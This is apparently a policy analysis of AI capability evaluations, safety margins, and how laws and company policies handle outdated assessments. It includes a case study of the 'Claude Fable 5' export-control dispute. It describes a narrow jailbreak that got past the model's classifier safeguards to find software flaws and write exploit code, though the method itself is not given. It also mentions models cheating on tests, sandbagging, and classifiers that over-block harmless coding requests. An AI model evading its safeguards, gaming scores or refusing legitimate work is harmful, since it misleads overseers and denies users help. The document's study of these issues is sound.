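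METR thought that most reasonable versions of this calculation would give a horizon below 20 hours. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for AI to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive on its own outside human control. So its conclusion allowed for roughly a sevenfold increase over the measured horizon.

It also checked whether the test had missed gains that were already available. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest benefits beyond 5 million. OpenAI's own Codex scaffold did worse than METR's. OpenAI said it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically, though METR didn't verify this. In the notation above, these checks are evidence that $A$ was close to 1.

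A later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, provides a partial check on the projection. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, where a model gets credit without properly doing the task. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's July 2026 report on the test. The lower figure is within the worst case for April, but the higher one is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

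For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had moved the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. A safety margin can't sensibly cover a 24-fold disagreement about what a model has already done, so the evaluator has to settle the scoring first.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator requires more protection for any model with a cyber time horizon of at least 8 hours. The regulator approves a model measured at 2 hours, which leaves a fourfold margin.

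As in UK AISI's tests of the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens then lifts the estimate to about 14 hours. The model has passed the threshold by 6 hours without any change to its weights, and the margin needed to cover the change was

$$\frac{14}{2} = 7$$

With a sevenfold margin, the regulator would have approved only models measured at 8/7 hours or less, which is about 1 hour 9 minutes.

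If the horizon grows as a power of the budget, these two figures imply an exponent of $\log 7 / \log 20 \approx 0.65$. The model would then cross the threshold at about 21 million tokens. At 100 million tokens, the same rule would require an elevenfold margin rather than a sevenfold one, and UK AISI says the latest models reached higher scores at budgets above that.

The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. Only six of UK AISI's tasks take an expert 8 hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so there is little evidence near this threshold. If errors in human completion times can also shift cyber horizons by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for METR's software tasks, the full margin is $7 \times 2.3 \approx 16$, and a model would have to score 30 minutes or less.

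Running the test with 50 million tokens would be better, because the regulator would then see a 14-hour horizon and refuse the approval without needing a margin. Regulators should run the tests they can and keep margins for techniques that testers can't yet try.

Where large budgets are too expensive to test routinely, gains on earlier models may help predict the results. One recent model in UK AISI's tests went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the same increase in tokens, a sixfold gain. Applying that gain to the 2-hour model would have predicted 12 hours, compared with the actual 14. Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so such predictions would usually be somewhat low. UK AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs.

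### Jumps, overlaps and margins that are too wide

A smooth growth rate can be misleading because techniques arrive irregularly. If elicitation improved a model tenfold each year, but in a single jump, a regulator who assumed smooth growth would allow a margin of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ for a six-month approval. There would be no gain in half of all six-month periods, and in the other half the margin would be too small by a factor of about three.

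Past data can also make a trend look more certain than it is. UK AISI's 4.7-month doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, yet the next two models broke the trend. The error allowance $k$ therefore has to be larger than the spread in past data suggests, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much larger.

Gains also differ by domain. Davidson and colleagues report that training a model on human instructions and ratings gave a compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 for following instructions, but no gain on many standard language tests. A single margin would be too wide for some dangers and too narrow for others, so a regulator would need separate margins for hacking, biology and AI research.

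Gains from different techniques may overlap, in which case a smaller margin would be enough. Davidson and colleagues describe a case in which researchers added six enhancements, one after another, to a small programming model. Its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six enhancements lowered it slightly. Lifland and colleagues expected heavy overlap between two agent scaffolds, ReAct and LATS. But on one question-answering test, their separate gains were about 4 and 400, and their combined gain was about 1,800, slightly more than the product. These figures are rough extrapolations, but they are a reason for regulators not to count on overlap to keep gains small.

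The most practical objection is that a margin wide enough for the worst case would fail every frontier model. In the example, a sixteenfold margin sets the limit at 30 minutes, and the best models score 2 hours on the small budget. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a sevenfold margin makes protections start about 13 months earlier than with no margin, and a sixteenfold margin about 19 months earlier.

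Whether that is too much depends on what happens to a model that fails. Requiring better filters and monitoring a year early may be reasonable if it avoids a serious mistake. Banning release a year early would be much harder to justify. If every new model is bound to fail, the test no longer helps the regulator tell them apart, so it would be simpler to require the safeguards for all of them.

### Shorter approvals

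A regulator can avoid very wide margins by approving models for shorter periods. The table below keeps the invented 8-hour threshold and the 2.3-fold allowance for error. It assumes that the test already used a realistic budget, so $A$ is 1, and that $G(t)$ doubles every 4.7 months. That rate comes from successive new models. A single model would probably improve more slowly, since it gets no new training.

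| Approval period | Possible gain | Margin including error | Highest horizon that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 5.6 | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| 12 months | 5.9 | 13.5 | 36 minutes |
| 24 months | 34 | 79 | 6 minutes |

On these assumptions, a two-year approval is practically impossible, but a model with a 2-hour horizon could still get a three-month one. The margins are sensitive to the growth rate. UK AISI estimated from METR's results that horizons on software tasks were doubling about every 4 months. At that rate, the six-month margin would be 6.5 instead of 5.6.

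Short approvals don't protect against gains that were already available when the model was approved. If the 2-hour score came from a test with too few tokens, the model was already above the threshold that day, and even a one-week approval would have been a mistake. Short approvals also require more testing, although a six-month cycle seems feasible. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists risk assessment exercises from February to March and from August to October 2026.

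Davidson and colleagues add that developers may need a smaller safety margin if they watch how customers use a model and can cut off dangerous enhancements. Like a short approval, this works only while the developer controls access. If the weights are public or stolen, the margin has to cover everything people will ever learn to do with the model. That would be possible if gains from enhancements had a known limit. *Training Compute Thresholds* predicts that there will be some limit for the foreseeable future, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that any enhancement could make GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming. But nobody has measured this limit for a current model, and Davidson and colleagues list it among the questions for future research.

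## What happened when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 days after its release?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model because of something researchers had found after its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that this was the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The dispute was about whether the model's safeguards worked. Nobody had underestimated the model's capabilities, so a wider safety margin on the capability tests would not have prevented the dispute.

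### The release and the tests before it

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that helps defenders find and fix flaws in their software. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

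Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic never claimed that the underlying model was unable to do harm, so the case for giving the public the same model depended on the safeguards.

The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

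The government's conclusions from its tests are less clear. A person close to Anthropic said that the government had approved the deployment, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that the government knew about the release and did not object. Officials, however, appeared to accuse Anthropic of going ahead without explicit approval, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

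An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could share models with the government up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026). Fable 5 came out only a week later, but several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

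### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding with White House officials and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

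The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The NSA replied that it believed people could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Accounts of the next few hours conflict. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* summarises a Politico report that officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. on Friday giving it 90 minutes to take both models down and citing only a "national security threat".

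A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model abroad or to any foreign person, "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The rule covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

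### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Officials thought the jailbreak was serious and that Anthropic was not treating it that way. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it, but a source close to the company denied any refusal.

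The government also had concerns that predated the jailbreak. Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the controls were partly a response to suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the controls without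 being their only cause.

Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. When it later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the law to set out a process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

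Two outside experts who saw the research largely agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the report showed ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, found some valid results but "no unique capabilities" that justified the reaction, according to TechSpot (2026). Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the report, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the controls. The letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because Moussouris says her co-signers had not yet read the report.

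### What the finding overturned

Amazon's result concerned the claim that Fable 5's safeguards kept ordinary users from using abilities the model was known to have. Nobody found that the model could do more than Anthropic's tests had shown, so the result did not reveal an elicitation gap like the one Naptime exposed in GPT-4 Turbo.

Whether it disproved that claim depends on how broadly the jailbreak worked. The testers had reported finding no universal jailbreak, and the discovery of a narrow one two days after launch is consistent with that. If officials were right that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full abilities, the safeguards had failed at their main job. The published evidence favours Anthropic's account, because neither the government nor Amazon has shown Fable 5 doing anything under the jailbreak that weaker models could not.

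Anthropic's comparison leaves open whether the jailbreak could unlock work that only the strongest model can do. Moussouris says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. If weaker models can find the same flaws, success on them doesn't settle the question. A better test would be to try the jailbreak on Fable 5 with hard hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can solve and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it does not report such a test.

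Anthropic compared what the jailbroken model had produced with what people could already get elsewhere, while officials were more worried about what else the jailbreak might unlock. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Officials were in effect using a model's capability rating to decide whether its jailbreak was an emergency, which would explain why the government left GPT-5.5 alone even though it could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

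The case is therefore good evidence that findings about safeguards can go out of date quickly, though it does little to show that capability evaluations miss capabilities. It also shows why a developer needs to measure capabilities as well as safeguards, since without a capability test nobody could say how much harm a broken safeguard would allow.

### Notice, evidence and breadth

It was reasonable for officials to act quickly if they believed that anyone could turn Fable 5 into a powerful hacking tool. Anthropic could switch the model off within hours, while the public would have kept access during a long procedure. A short pause while experts examined the report would have been easier to defend than what followed.

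The government disclosed very little evidence. Its letter gave no specific details of the concern, and Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Amazon had notified Anthropic, which had reviewed what it believed was the report behind the order, but Anthropic couldn't check why officials rated the finding as more serious than it did. Outsiders couldn't judge the order either, because the government had not made it public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) analysed it.

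In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said no such review was required. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, not a statement by CAISI, but if it is accurate, it is hard to see which government test supported the order.

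The order was both too broad and too narrow for dealing with a jailbreak. It covered Mythos 5, although the reported problem was with safeguards meant to make Fable 5 safe for the public. It barred citizens of allied countries. It also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, which risked excluding people who could help with a fix. But it didn't forbid US citizens to use the jailbreak. Restrictions by nationality make much more sense as a response to fear of foreign intelligence services.

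Lawyers also questioned whether export law applied. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal basis plausible, but noted that using a model remotely may not count as an "export", because the weights never leave the company's servers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI was more critical, telling Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

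### What it took to lift the controls

The government did not publish a test that Anthropic could pass to get the models back. The press reported during the first week that officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled.

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress" and let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter also exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and these partners (Mayer Brown, 2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if vetting users can replace filtering their requests. Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos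 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that it was still unclear what Anthropic had had to do to satisfy the government.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic, none of which required a measurable level of safety. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, they were to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity.

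Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the model may give some information in the remaining cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch someone who kept trying. Still, the government could have announced at the start that it would accept a model that Anthropic openly said people could jailbreak, since it ended up doing so.

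### The cost to users

The public lost access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, until 1 July. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, so the shutdown also took a tool away from people fixing software flaws.

Some of the disruption continued after the models returned. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, a "safety margin" that made dangerous requests less likely to get through. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

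Before the controls ended, Moussouris predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defence. Afterwards, she complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defensive tasks now fell back to Opus 4.8, and that most organisations needing help would never qualify for Mythos. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with adjusted safety interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

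### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, in the same weeks. On 26 June it said that, at the administration's request, it would first offer a preview to selected partners the government had approved, then release the model more widely in the following weeks. Wingrove and Metz describe this as a response to government pressure and mention no jailbreak or failed test. By 18 July the software developer Simon Willison had cited competition from GPT-5.6 Sol as a reason for Anthropic to keep Fable 5 in its subscriptions (Willison, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026)).

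Holding a model back before release is less disruptive than withdrawing it from people who already depend on it. It also gives a small group of users time to find problems that testers missed. But OpenAI's agreement was only partly voluntary, since it came two weeks after the government restricted a competitor's model. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the June order.

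## What do current laws and company policies require when an assessment goes out of date?

Most AI rules concern the assessment a developer makes before releasing a model. Fewer cover what happens if someone later shows that the model can do more than the assessment found, and the US government had to rely on export law when it restricted Fable 5.

In the worked example from the discussion of safety margins, a developer tests a model with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, measures a cyber time horizon of 2 hours and releases the model. Outside researchers later allow 50 million tokens and measure 14 hours, although the developer has changed nothing. The table shows how five sets of rules and commitments would treat the new result.

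| Instrument | Elicitation standard | Does the new result require a reassessment? | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | State of the art, and at least as good as the relevant attackers' | Yes, if it materially undermines the case for release | The developer, then the EU's AI Office | More safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California's SB 53 | None | Not expressly | The developer | A fine if the developer makes misleading claims about the risk |
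| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None | Not expressly, but a state regulator can add rules | The developer and the regulator | Depends partly on those rules |
| US federal testing framework | Unpublished | Unpublished | Federal agencies, with the developer's consent | Unpublished |
| White House accord | None | No | The company, its auditor and its board | Nothing legally binding |

### The EU's standard for elicitation

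The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced ones. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, that it complies by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

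The safety part of the code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has the most detailed elicitation standard of the five. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The code's examples are fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolds and tools. It doesn't set a token budget or name a scaffold.

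"State of the art" is defined as the forefront of research, which goes beyond the best practice that providers accept among themselves. A company therefore can't defend a weak test by saying that its competitors' tests are just as weak.

The code adds two minimum requirements. First, elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could achieve. This is close to Redwood Research's idea of a test team at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Second, elicitation must match how people are expected to use the model, including the scaffolds and tools that companies already use with similar models. In the example, ordinary attackers could afford 50 million tokens, so the developer's original test would probably have breached the standard on the day of release, before anyone discovered anything new.

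Testers also need suitable resources. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, enough computing power for long runs, and engineers to look for software faults or refusals that lower the score. Testers should also have access to a helpful-only version of the model if one exists. Palisade Research took only a few weeks to improve GPT-4o's results on hacking exercises, so 20 business days is a reasonable minimum, though it leaves little time for difficult tasks.

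The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared this standard with what eight companies reported doing. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and some results on weapons-related tests that counted success in any of five attempts. Both are recognised elicitation methods, but a persistent user could make many more than five attempts.

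The code also requires companies to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for under-elicitation, capability improvements after the assessment and the accuracy of similar past assessments. These correspond closely to the factors $A$, $G(t)$ and $k$ in the earlier margin calculation. The code gives no method for estimating them and requires only that the margin be "appropriate". A company could comply on paper with a margin of 1.5, even though the example required 7.

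### When a model report has to change

A signatory must normally give the AI Office a report by the time it releases a model, explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must describe each relevant evaluation and how the company elicited the model's abilities, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Later testers need these details to rerun an old evaluation, but most academic papers omit them.

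The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. In the example, the developer could write that its case for release fails if anyone measures a horizon above 8 hours. The 14-hour result would then meet the developer's own condition. A vaguer condition, such as "a significant increase in capability", would leave much more room to argue about whether the result met it.

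A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release has been "materially undermined". Three of the code's five examples bear directly on elicitation:

- The model's capabilities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, extra tools or more test-time compute. (Affordances are the resources and access a model has in use.)
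- People's use of the model, or the systems they build it into, has changed materially.
- New developments have undermined the validity of the earlier tests, improved the state of the art in evaluation, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

The last of these clearly covers a new technique applied to an unchanged model, regardless of who found the technique or whether the developer offers it to customers.

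The conditions that require an update also require the company to repeat its full risk assessment, although it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. The repeated evaluations must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which by then includes the new technique. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must also restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". In the example, the developer might keep its biology results, rerun the hacking tests with 50 million tokens, and then limit access to the model until better filters are ready.

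The timing depends on who caused the change. If the developer deliberately changes the model, for example by adding tools, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. If outsiders discover a technique, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it. The code sets no deadline for approving an update, but once the company approves one, it must give it to the AI Office within five business days. A company that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach must report it within five days. The open-ended time limit for new techniques allows careful testing, but anyone can already be using the technique in the meantime.

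### Regular updates and their exceptions

The code also sets deadlines, so it doesn't rely entirely on companies noticing that something has changed. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They must review their overall safety framework, which sets out how they manage risk, at least once a year.

The six-month rule has an exception for a model whose capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report. In the example, the developer could argue that the model always had a 14-hour horizon and only people's knowledge of it had changed, so no regular update would be due. The developer would still have to update after a development that shows the assessment to be inaccurate. But that duty depends on someone recognising such a development, and regular reviews are most useful when nobody has recognised one.

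A better reading is that the exception covers models that people can't get more out of than before. The code states that signatories should interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. It also lists more test-time compute as an example of a material change in capabilities or affordances, which supports this reading.

Once a company has released a better model, the earlier one may no longer be among its most capable, in which case the six-month rule stops applying to it. Yet GPT-3 was about two years old when Kojima and colleagues found that adding one sentence to its prompt greatly improved its arithmetic. Under the code, developers are responsible for continuing to monitor models that old.

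Between full assessments, companies must run lighter tests at trigger points they choose and justify. The code suggests basing the trigger points on time, training compute, test-time compute, access to the model or affordances. The lighter tests don't have to meet the elicitation standard, which makes frequent testing practical, but a quick test with a poor scaffold could miss the change it was meant to detect.

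Companies can also skip outside evaluation and six-month updates for a "similarly safe or safer" model, one that scores no higher than an already accepted reference model on relevant benchmarks. But two models can score the same with one scaffold and differently with another, because some models gain much more than others from a better scaffold. The code doesn't allow the exemption, however, if a company knows of a difference that could foreseeably make the new model riskier, and it requires a wide margin for measurement error.

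If a new technique later shows that the reference model was not safe, a company has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped for every model that relied on the original. Those models may be exposed to the same technique throughout those six months.

### How the AI Office can find out and what it can do

Companies must monitor their models after release. The code's suggested methods include bug bounties, public leaderboards, contact with independent researchers and searches of software repositories and forums. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators can more easily discover that an old assessment is wrong, because they don't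 need a jailbreak to see what the underlying model can do.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself instead of accepting the developer's conclusion, for example after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

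It is less certain that the AI Office would notice a new technique. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned in a statement that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the office. They recommended a foresight unit to do this and a safety unit of 100 staff. They also suggested reviewing the code about every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases. The code's standard moves with the state of the art, so a new scaffold wouldn't require an emergency change, but someone would have to read the research and know which reports it affects.

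### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on disclosure. According to Goodwin (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. In the report, large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside testers.

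In the example, nobody has modified the model, so the 14-hour result doesn't require a new report. A new report wouldn't be required if a customer built the better scaffold, either. If the developer built one into its own product, it could still argue that it had changed the product and not the model. The law leaves much of this to the company, which has to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

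Large developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework, a term the law doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2025), has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The annual review covers the company's procedures, so a company could conclude that they are still sound without retesting any model.

SB 53 sets no standard for elicitation, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception probably protected the developer in the example when it first reported a 2-hour horizon. Its position would be much weaker if it kept presenting 2 hours as the model's limit after seeing the new result. The law may therefore require a company to stop repeating an outdated finding without requiring it to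 produce a better one. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version has two tiers of duties. The heavier tier applies to large developers, who must publish risk management frameworks and follow them (Davis Polk, 2026).

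The original bill came closer to dealing with elicitation. It would have required large developers to describe how they tested whether a model could become more dangerous if someone modified it, ran it with more computing resources or combined it with other software. Those changes cover most of the techniques that have overturned past evaluations. The amendments replaced much of the bill's text with wording similar to California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California's law does not require developers to describe such tests.

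New York has one advantage, because a regulator there might be able to require retesting after a major new technique without waiting for another law. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A developer could argue, though, that the act doesn't allow a retesting rule.

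Congress could also override some of these state rules. A bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026).

### The federal framework and the White House accord

The federal government's testing system is voluntary and mostly secret. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to share models before release. It also told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the Treasury was to work on this with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for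 early government access*.

The administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework but did not make the contents public. It would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Three people familiar with the policy said it would cover the best models from US developers and exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

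The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A few days later, the group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records through a freedom of information request and lawsuit. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

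The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret, since published hacking tasks could leak into training data and show attackers which abilities it is worried about. But it could publish its rule for reopening an assessment without publishing any tasks. The public terms cover access before release, but many more users start looking for better techniques after release. Unless the unpublished parts go further, the government would have to rely on companies' cooperation or on other powers if it later learned that a model had been above the threshold all along.

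In September the White House obtained a broader set of promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should set up for frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure staff fix any problems
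- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

Monitoring capabilities "during deployment" could include trying new techniques on released models, but the accord doesn't require this or set a standard for elicitation. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its monitoring procedure even if the procedure used a two-year-old scaffold.

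The six signatories have since agreed that each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The commitments set no deadline for auditors to finish their work.

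The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. A company could narrow that freedom by including a rule for retesting released models in the internal standards due in January. Its auditor would then have a specific requirement to check.

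### What the companies' own policies require

Companies set rules for reassessment before governments did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is the amount of computation an older training method would have needed to get the same result. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

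In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months, explaining that the shorter cycle had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic measured post-training progress by the number of months elapsed because it had no better way to estimate the effect. The longer cycle needs a larger safety margin, but a rushed test can introduce a bigger error than three extra months of progress would.

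Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026, in the same revision that dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. It now publishes risk reports on all its deployed models every three to six months. These reports give the company a regular occasion to reconsider old findings, even when it hasn't trained a new model. How much it reconsiders depends on whether staff rerun the old tests with new methods or carry the old results forward.

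Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, reassessment depends more on changes to the model. After assessing a new frontier model, the company assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It also uses early warning tests with alert levels below its critical thresholds, which leaves some room for later gains. Better elicitation by outsiders doesn't produce a new version, so the rule for later versions would not clearly apply to the example.

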